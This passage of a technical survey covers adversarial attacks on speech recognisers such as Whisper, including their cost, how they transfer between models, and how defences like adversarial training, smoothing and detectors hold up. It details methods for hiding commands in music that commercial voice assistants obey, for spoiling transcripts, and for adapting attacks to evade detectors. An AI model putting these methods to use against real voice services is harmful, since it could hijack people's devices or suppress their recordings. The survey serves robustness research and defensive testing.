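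This hardly matters for an untargeted attack, because almost any large change to the vectors is enough. The encoder-based version of *GhostPrefix* ruined Whisper's transcripts without using the decoder.

### The smaller saving on a dedicated recogniser

In the benchmark, the language model accounted for nearly three quarters of the end-to-end running time. Whisper's decoder is far smaller than that model, and Ziv and colleagues did not test a dedicated recogniser, so the saving from attacking only Whisper's encoder has to be estimated.

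Under teacher forcing, the decoder adds about 15% to the arithmetic of Whisper's forward pass. If arithmetic determines the running time, leaving out the decoder makes each step about 1.15 times as fast. The saving could be larger if the graphics card spends most of its time starting small operations. In that case, removing the decoder from Whisper large might cut the time by half or slightly more, because the model has as many decoder layers as encoder layers and each decoder layer has an additional attention stage.

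Olivier and Raj's targeted attack on Whisper medium, which also has equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers, took 25 minutes. By these estimates, an encoder-only attack would take roughly 12 to 22 minutes, assuming it needs no additional steps, which nobody has shown. It would save less time on compressed versions of Whisper with only a few decoder layers, and almost none on a CTC model, which has no decoder to remove.

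The attacker would still need the decoder to find out whether the attack had worked. Occasional checks add little computation, but an attacker without access to the decoder can't check at all.

### What queries cost

An attacker who has none of the victim's weights cannot compute its gradient, but can submit a recording, look at the output, change the recording and try again. Each submission is a query, and how much work the attack takes depends mainly on the number of queries instead of the number of gradient steps.

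A query provides much less information than a gradient. One backward pass shows how the loss would respond to a change in each sample of the recording. An attacker who changed one sample at a time would need 16,000 queries per second of audio to get the same information, and would have to repeat them after each update. Practical methods change many samples at once and keep the changes that help, but they still need a large number of queries.

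Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, collected approximate figures for earlier targeted attacks:

| What the attacker sees | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for the possible outputs | 100,000–300,000 |
| The final transcript only | 10,000 |
| The transcript with a confidence score, plus a surrogate model | 1,500 |

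Fang and colleagues counted 30,000 queries when they ran the transcript-only attack themselves. At a hypothetical one second per query, 10,000 queries would take almost three hours and 300,000 about three and a half days. An autoregressive victim must also decode a full transcript token by token for each query.

Queries to the victim run on the operator's hardware, but *SoK* notes that most proprietary recognisers charge for each one and that a long series can alert the operator. Using a surrogate avoids both problems, because the attacker computes gradients on a downloaded model and sends the victim only the finished recording. Researchers call the attack transferable if it still works on the victim.

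In 2018 Carlini and Wagner left open whether their perturbations would transfer to other models. An attacker who relies on transfer gets no feedback from the victim, so they don't know how far they can lower the loudness limit before the attack fails, or whether it has already failed and they should continue.

### Four small recognisers in place of the victim

Fang and colleagues report the strongest results for targeted transfer with ZQ-Attack, which uses four small open recognisers as surrogates. Two have convolutional encoders, and two have Conformer encoders, which combine convolution with self-attention. A perturbation that fools all four is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one.

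The attack hides a short command in a song. It starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command and searches for the lowest volume at which all four surrogates still transcribe it. Gradient steps then reshape this quiet speech to make it harder to hear while the surrogates still output the command.

At each step, the attack goes through the surrogates in random order. The first computes a gradient for the current perturbation. The second does so for the current perturbation and for the version that the first has just updated, and so on. Four surrogates therefore need

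$$1+2+3+4=10$$

gradients per step, where simply averaging over the four models would take four. One run took about 10 minutes on a single RTX 3080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. It can produce several candidate recordings, because the attack keeps every version that all four surrogates transcribe correctly.

ZQ-Attack succeeded with all ten test commands on each of 16 open models, including four sizes of Whisper, at an average SNR of 19.7 dB. In a separate test on Whisper large-v3, it also succeeded with all ten, at 23.5 dB. Its success rate on four commercial services was also 100%, at an average SNR of 21.9 dB. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced none of the commands on those services.

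Fang and colleagues required an exact transcript, but they counted a command as a success if at least one of its recordings worked. When they played ten recordings of each command to voice assistants, up to three times each, an average of 6.6 worked. An attacker who could not query the victim would not know which recordings to use. For many commands, the published SNR differs between services, which suggests that the researchers selected a different recording for each service.

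The task was also easier than changing what a speaker says, because a song contains less competing speech than a spoken sentence and the perturbation begins as a recording of the command. Some of the recorded speech remained audible. The study's 38 listeners, wearing headphones, noticed background speech in 46% of the attack recordings and identified 23% of the commands after a second hearing.

ZQ-Attack may therefore transfer partly because every recogniser has learned to transcribe speech, including quiet speech. Consistent with this, attacks made with a single surrogate had an average success rate of 81%, though their perturbations were 5.4 dB louder than those made with four. Playing the quiet command to the victims before any gradient steps would show how much the optimisation contributes.

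### Spoiling a transcript on an unseen model

Three more recent studies set an easier goal. They optimise towards a chosen text on the surrogate, but count an attack on the victim as successful if about half or more of the characters in the transcript are wrong.

Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, used DeepSpeech 2 as the surrogate and added a second term to the loss:

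$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{attack}}+\beta\,\bigl(1-\cos(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t))\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is a recording of the target text and $E$ is an early layer of WavLM, a model trained on large amounts of speech to produce general-purpose representations. The new term resembles the encoder-only loss, but it is added to the usual loss instead of replacing it. Each step also needs a pass through the early layers of WavLM.

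They added this term to three older attacks and tested the results on 200 LibriSpeech recordings:

| Attack computed on DeepSpeech 2 | Success on Whisper large-v3 | With the added term | SNR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 29.5% | 60.0% | 8.8 and 8.8 dB |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 38.5% | 60.0% | 7.6 and 8.1 dB |
| FAAG | 10.5% | 42.0% | 15.0 and 13.1 dB |

The average success rate of the Carlini and Wagner version rose from 19% to 50% on two commercial services. The deeper layers of WavLM helped less than the early ones. Jin, Su and colleagues suggest that early layers capture basic sound patterns that most recognisers share, while deeper layers depend more on how each model was trained. They left targeted transfer to future work.

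These perturbations are loud. At 8.8 dB, the perturbation has more than a third of the speech's amplitude.

AudioShield, which Jin, Cao and colleagues built to keep callers' conversations out of automatic transcripts, reached higher success rates with the same surrogate. These averaged 82.4% on four commercial services and 80.9% on three open models (Whisper large-v3 and two recognisers based on language models). The researchers excluded empty transcripts on the commercial services and endlessly repeated text on the open models as anomalies.

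The attack trains the perturbation on a recording of a chosen text, and its success rate varies with the text. The averages above are for "open the door". On one service where that text gave 80%, the average over ten texts was 71%. Removing the term that relates the perturbation to the encoded target speech lowered average success on the commercial services from 82% to 65%.

Encoding and decoding the voice added 409 milliseconds of delay in a live test, compared with about 6 for playing a stored perturbation. Listeners rated AudioShield's sound quality 2.9 out of 5, about twice the scores of the three older universal attacks in the same test. It scored 2.5 on an automatic measure, compared with 4.0 for unaltered speech.

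Sun and colleagues used Whisper small as the surrogate for DUAP, their universal perturbation against speech and speaker recognition. It succeeded on an average of 76% of recordings across three commercial services. Two comparisons in the same study help separate the effect of optimisation from that of loudness. When the perturbation was trained only to fool speaker recognition, it still spoiled an average of 24% of transcripts across five speech recognisers, at an SNR of 3.3 dB. The complete attack spoiled 86% but was also about 10 dB louder. An older universal attack, at an SNR of −21.8 dB, spoiled every transcript on all five. At that volume, success on an unseen model is weak evidence that it shares weaknesses with the surrogate.

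| Attack | Surrogate | Success on the victim | Average on commercial services | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZQ-Attack | four small recognisers | exact command from at least one recording | 100% | 21.9 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner with WavLM term | DeepSpeech 2 | half the characters wrong | 50% | 8.8 dB |
| AudioShield | DeepSpeech 2 | half the characters wrong | 82% | not applicable |
| DUAP | Whisper small | half the characters wrong | 76% | −7.0 dB |

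The studies used different recordings and different sets of services, so the percentages do not rank the methods.

### Why earlier attacks almost never transferred

In 2020 *SoK* reported that optimised audio attacks were unlikely to transfer, even between two models with the same architecture, training data, settings and random seed. Its explanation was that graphics processors introduce small random differences during training, which are enough to give each model different weaknesses.

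*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputed this, arguing that the earlier perturbations were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech and that robust perturbations matter more than similarity between models. Five of its ten commands transferred to other recognisers when it used a method designed to make the perturbations more robust.

The goal of the attack explains much of the disagreement. *SoK* concerned targeted attacks, but a perturbation that fails to produce a chosen sentence on a new model may still spoil the transcript, which is enough for an untargeted attack. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* had already reported untargeted transfer in 2019, using an attack that distorts speech with signal processing and needs no gradients. Recordings made to defeat the model that was hardest to fool worked on every other model in the study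 at least 42% of the time.

Olivier and colleagues tested more directly how the attacker's goal affects transfer. They trained five small Conformer recognisers and computed perturbations that only had to put the word "But" at the start of the correct transcript. These transferred to the other four models 18% of the time on average, whereas comparable experiments with whole target sentences had found no transfer. Attacks on an image classifier also transferred less often as the attacker tried to control more of its ranked predictions, although they still worked on the original model.

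Newer training methods also make a difference. Wav2Vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM use self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns from unlabelled recordings, typically by predicting hidden parts of them. Olivier and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, at an average SNR of 30 dB, then tested them on other models.

| Victim | Match with the target sentence | Words of the original wrong |
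|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on data similar to the surrogates' | 50–81% | 100% |
| Pretrained on other or additional data | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The match is one minus the word error rate measured against the target, so partly correct sentences count towards it. A 50% match therefore doesn't mean that half the attacks produced the exact sentence.

Pretrained models could be more alike in other ways, so the researchers also compared Wav2Vec 2.0 models with and without pretraining. Between pretrained models with the same amount of labelled training data, 25–47% of the target's characters transferred. When only one of the two models was pretrained, the figure was below 12%, which amounts to no transfer because two unrelated sentences already match by about 15–20% on this measure.

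Olivier and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to transcribe speech from only some of the patterns in it, and that two models may rely on different ones. Pretraining a model to predict the sound itself would require more of these patterns, so pretrained models would have more in common. The researchers did not measure this overlap.

Shared pretraining cannot explain all the newer results. AudioShield's surrogate is DeepSpeech 2, the type of model on which targeted transfer had failed, and its looser goal better explains its success. ZQ-Attack produces exact phrases without pretrained surrogates, but it hides quiet speech in music and needs only one working recording per command. Even untargeted transfer can fail, as Semantic Gambit's three-second perturbations for Wav2Vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper.

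Making targeted perturbations transfer also took more computation. Olivier and colleagues ran 10,000 steps through two large surrogates, or 20,000 forward and backward passes per recording, and used a third model to choose the version most likely to transfer. They kept using dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. This slowed progress on the surrogates, but without it the perturbations did not transfer.

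By comparison, Olivier and Raj's white-box attack on Whisper took at most 2,000 passes and produced exact sentences. None of these transfer experiments made Whisper replace a speaker's sentence with a chosen one.

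## Why defenders need cheap attacks, and how defences raise the cost

Engineers defending a recogniser against perturbations often have to compute more of them than an attacker would. They need attacks to test the model, and if they also train it on attacks, they need new ones throughout training.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to transcribe perturbed recordings correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as one optimisation inside another:

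$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The inner part looks for the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the harm. In practice, the software runs $K$ steps of PGD on a batch of recordings and then updates the weights once. Each update changes the model, so earlier perturbations may no longer be the most harmful, and the software computes new ones for every batch.

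Every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update. A training step with $K$ attack steps therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as usual. The table applies this rule to Whisper medium and about 30 hours of Polish speech. *TransferBreaker* gives a time of 0.42 hours for one ordinary epoch (a pass through this data) on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

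| Attack steps per batch | Relative computation | One epoch | Four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.42 h | 1.7 h |
| $K=10$ | 11 | 4.6 h | 18 h |
| $K=200$ | 201 | 84 h | 14 days |

Olivier and Raj used 200 steps for a single untargeted attack on this model. OpenAI trained Whisper on more than 20,000 times as much speech as in this example, so adversarial training on that scale would take far more computation.

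The rule somewhat overstates the running time. With ten attack steps, training took 2.91 hours per epoch, 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, even though the model also trained on the unaltered recordings. One reason is that attack steps don't compute gradients for the weights. They also don't repeat the data loading and weight updates that take up part of ordinary training time.

Early speech studies kept $K$ small. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) used single-step FGSM to improve recognition of noisy speech. Average WER on a noisy test collection fell from 11.05% to 9.49%, but WER on its clean recordings rose from 3.21% to 3.51%.

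*MIXPGD* (Huq, Zhang and Hu, 2023) compares several kinds of adversarial training on a small CTC recogniser with recurrent layers. One of them, feature scattering, doesn't use the correct transcript. It computes perturbations that push the model's output away from its output on the clean recording. The paper's own method, mixPGD, combines feature scattering with the usual CTC loss.

| WER under attack | No defence | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Feature scattering | mixPGD |
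|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.8% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| FGSM (1 step) | 48.7% | 40.2% | 39.2% | 39.1% | 35.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 69.7% | 40.3% | 39.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 75.6% | 40.5% | 41.0% | 47.6% | 35.4% |

Training on single-step attacks protected this model about as well as training on PGD, which takes more computation. The perturbations were limited to 0.00004, which on the usual waveform scale is barely more than the smallest step a 16-bit audio file can store, so the result may not hold for louder ones.

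*TransferBreaker* applies adversarial training to much larger transformers. It considers companies that fine-tune a public model such as Whisper and keep the result private, though an attacker can still use the public version as a surrogate. The researchers trained with only ten attack steps and, partly to compensate, allowed louder perturbations than in their tests. The table gives their results for Whisper medium on Polish, with test perturbations at 27 dB.

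| Fine-tuning method | Hours per epoch | WER, no attack | WER, attack computed on public model | WER, attack computed on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 9.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.91 | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Training on attacks against the public model | – | 11.0% | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| Full *TransferBreaker* method | 5.20 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 57.5% |

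Doubling standard adversarial training to eight epochs lowered the 44.0% only to 41.5%. Training on the perturbations an attacker was likely to use, those computed on the public model, was more effective. Because the public model never changes, an engineer could also save computation by computing each recording's perturbation once and reusing it in every epoch.

This kind of protection is narrow, however, because the WER rises to 65.8% if the attacker obtains the private weights. The full method also trains on perturbations computed with both models' gradients, which takes more time and lowers that figure only to 57.5%.

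### When a weak attack makes a model look strong

The computation needed for attacks limits testing as well as training. Żelasko and colleagues used seven PGD steps and 100 recordings. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) used up to 500 steps, but on a reduced test set because the attacks took so much computation. If a short attack does little damage, the tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack was too weak.

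In Huq and colleagues' results, for example, feature scattering defends as well as training on PGD when tested with FGSM alone, with a WER of 39.1% compared with 39.2%. Under 100 steps of PGD, it does clearly worse, with 47.6% compared with 41.0%.

A defence can also mislead a tester by blocking the gradient. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* tested whether neural codecs, networks that compress audio, could remove perturbations before the audio reached Whisper base. A codec replaces each part of its internal representation with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny change to the audio usually doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the true gradient through this step is almost always zero.

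A common way around this is to calculate the gradient as if the codec left the signal unchanged. The researchers combined this approximation with averaging over eight noisy copies of the recording at every step. With each sample of the perturbation limited to 0.005, the WER was only 7% when a codec called EnCodec was used as the defence. Ordinary PGD at the same limit had raised the WER to 77% on undefended Whisper.

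The codec protected less than this suggests. Another attack replaced the choice of a single codebook entry with a weighted average of entries, which has a useful gradient. This attack did not average over repeated passes, so it needed only about an eighth as many passes through the recogniser, yet it generally did much more damage.

These attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker takes the defence into account. Żelasko and colleagues found a similar difference when they defended DeepSpeech 2 by regenerating each recording with a vocoder. PGD produced a WER of 32% when it was computed without the vocoder and 77% when its gradients passed through both the vocoder and DeepSpeech 2.

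A tester who uses only one attack, even a strong one, can draw the wrong conclusion. In Olivier and Raj's comparison of architectures, recurrent models resisted Carlini and Wagner's attack better than transformers did, but transformers resisted PGD better.

The comparison also included a genetic attack, which keeps a population of random perturbations and repeatedly selects and recombines the most harmful ones. It needs no gradients, so it is useful against defences that obstruct them. Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded on the large Wav2Vec 2.0 model, but the genetic attack raised that model's WER only from 3% to 11% at 20 dB, so testing with the genetic attack alone would have made the model seem more robust than it was.

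A standard evaluation therefore needs untargeted and targeted gradient attacks, with a gradient-free attack as a check. The gradient attacks should run until further steps add little. The evaluation should cover several architectures and a range of loudness limits. If the model has a defence, the gradients should pass through it. Random noise at the same loudness limit is a control that takes little computing. In the codec study, noise limited to 0.005 barely changed undefended Whisper's WER, which shows that PGD's effect did not come from loudness alone.

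More steps can't make up for computing the attack on the wrong model. *TransferBreaker* tested its defended Polish version of Whisper medium with 1,000 steps of PGD computed on the public model, and the WER was 22.5%, slightly less than the 24.2% from its usual 50-step attack. Fifty steps computed on the defended model itself produced a WER of 57.5%.

### Averaging over the defender's noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input before the model processes it. In image classification, the software classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label:

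$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\;P\bigl(f(x+\eta)=k\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, noisy copies of the clean and attacked inputs are statistically very similar, so the most common label should rarely change.

Voting is harder with sentences. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they aligned 16 transcripts in time and voted on each word separately. Noise with $\sigma=0.02$ raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 9.7% to 63%. Word voting lowered it to 50%, and combining voting with training on noisy speech lowered it to 12%.

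An attacker can't know what noise the defender will draw, so the perturbation has to work on average, as it did across Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms. The gradient of the average loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta L\bigl(f(x+\delta+\eta_j),\,y\bigr).$$

Each of the $m$ terms needs its own forward and backward pass. Olivier and Raj used $m=16$ in their adaptive attacks, so their 50-step PGD attack needed 800 forward and 800 backward passes per recording. Averaging 16 samples reduces the random error in the gradient to about a quarter of the error with one sample. An attacker could instead draw one new sample at each step and take more steps, as Qin and colleagues did.

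Even with this averaging, the targeted attacks needed perturbations about ten times larger to get part of the target sentence into the transcript. Voting also requires the defender to transcribe 16 copies of every recording, including the harmless ones.

In their later study of Whisper, Olivier and Raj briefly tested a simpler version of smoothing on the base model.

| Whisper base | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB |
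|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Noise with $\sigma=0.02$ | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Noise with $\sigma=0.03$ | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

At 35 dB, the weaker noise cut the WER under attack from 90.3% to 35.6% but almost tripled the error rate on clean speech. Stronger noise made both figures worse.

Olivier and Raj applied PGD to the smoothed model. In 2021 they had averaged gradients over several noise samples at each step, but they don't report doing so here. If the attack drew new noise at every step, its 200 steps would have done some averaging anyway. A fully adapted attack might still push the WER above 35.6%, so that figure is not a reliable upper limit.

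### Detecting attacks from output probabilities

A defender can also try to detect attacked recordings and reject them. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) looks for signs of uncertainty in the recogniser's output. At every output step, the recogniser gives each token a probability. *DistriBlock* calculates simple properties of these probabilities, such as the median, the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) and the change since the previous step, then combines the values from all steps into one score per recording.

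The simplest detector learns the normal range of a score from ordinary speech and flags recordings outside it, so it needs no attacked recordings for training. In random pairs of one clean recording and one altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the altered one looked more suspicious 99% of the time, averaged over seven recognisers. The figure was 97% when the ordinary speech was noisy. Detection took about 20 milliseconds per recording.

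Untargeted attacks were harder to detect. The same measure fell to 87% for PGD and 60% for the genetic attack, where guessing would give 50%. The genetic attack also damaged the transcripts least.

Pizarro and colleagues tested the detectors against an adaptive attacker by running another 1,000 gradient steps on finished targeted perturbations, with a penalty for scores that differed from those of normal speech. The detectors' average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, close to guessing. The additional steps were half the number Olivier and Raj allowed for an entire targeted attack on Whisper.

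The perturbations also became much louder. Their average SNR fell by 19 to 40 dB, depending on the recogniser, so their amplitude rose by a factor of nine to a hundred. This made possible another check, in which the software filtered the recording, transcribed it again and compared the two transcripts. The check identified 88% to 97% of recordings correctly.

The adaptive attack did not try to evade this filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could also require the filtered recording to produce the target, which would add a second pass through the recogniser to each step. The experiment therefore shows that evading the detector makes an attack louder, but it does not show that the two checks together would stop an attacker who planned for both.

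### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

Most of these defences assume that the attacker adds a small signal to the waveform. Liao and colleagues' feature-vocoder attack instead changes the speech representation from WavLM, a pretrained model, by at most 10% of its overall size. A vocoder then turns the changed representation back into sound. A penalty discourages jitter and excess high-frequency sound.

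All the attacks were optimised on undefended Whisper small, and the same recordings were then tested on defended versions of the model. The table gives the WER on LibriSpeech.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | Refined momentum attack | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training (four versions) | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
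| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| AudioPure (a generative model that cleans the audio) | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training looks almost perfect against PGD here, but only because the gradients came from the undefended model. *TransferBreaker*'s results for attacks computed on the adversarially trained model suggest that a white-box attacker would do far more damage.

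Adversarial training did little to weaken the feature-vocoder attack. This training uses certain perturbations within a set limit, and regenerated speech can differ from the original waveform in ways it did not include. The vocoder alone doesn't explain the recogniser's errors, because the WER was only 6.6% without the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser. People transcribed the attacked recordings with a WER of only 5.5%.

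Engineers could train the recogniser on these attacks, but each one takes about 10 seconds to compute. The 100-hour part of LibriSpeech has roughly 28,500 recordings, so attacking each one once would take about 79 hours on one graphics card. Larger batches might shorten this, but engineers would have to recompute the attacks in every epoch because the model changes as it trains. A faster version of the attack would therefore help defenders as well as attackers.

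### When the attacker pays only once

Increasing the computation an attack needs gives some protection against attackers who have to compute a new perturbation for every recording. If they had to average over 16 noise samples, a two-minute attack on Whisper medium would take about half an hour. That would deter someone who wanted to alter thousands of files, and it rules out attacks with a deadline.

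The same increase matters much less for a reusable perturbation. Raina and colleagues trained their muting prefix for Whisper medium in 8.4 hours, and 16 times as much computation would take 134 hours. That is 48 seconds per recording if the prefix is used on 10,000 recordings, and about half a second if it is used on a million. By contrast, a defender who transcribes 16 copies of each recording has to keep doing so for as long as the service runs.

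A defence protects against reusable perturbations only if it stops them from working. In Liao and colleagues' tests, a muting prefix trained on undefended Whisper small produced a WER of 99.5% on that model but about 6% on the adversarially trained versions, almost the same as without an attack. The prefix also failed against the low-pass filter, AudioPure and WaveGuard.

However, they did not train a new prefix on any of the defended models, so these results don't show whether a prefix that works against them exists. Raina and colleagues trained one for the ordinary Whisper small in only 2.6 hours, so an attacker with a defended model's weights could realistically try even if the training took many times longer.

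A defender could also replace the model regularly, so that each prefix works on fewer recordings before the attacker has to train another. Fine-tuning the same public model may not change it enough to stop existing attacks. Perturbations computed on public Whisper medium raised the WER of the ordinary fine-tuned Polish version from 9.6% to 86.7%. Those perturbations were made for individual recordings, though, and muting prefixes may transfer less well, since Raina and colleagues' prefixes failed completely on other sizes of Whisper.
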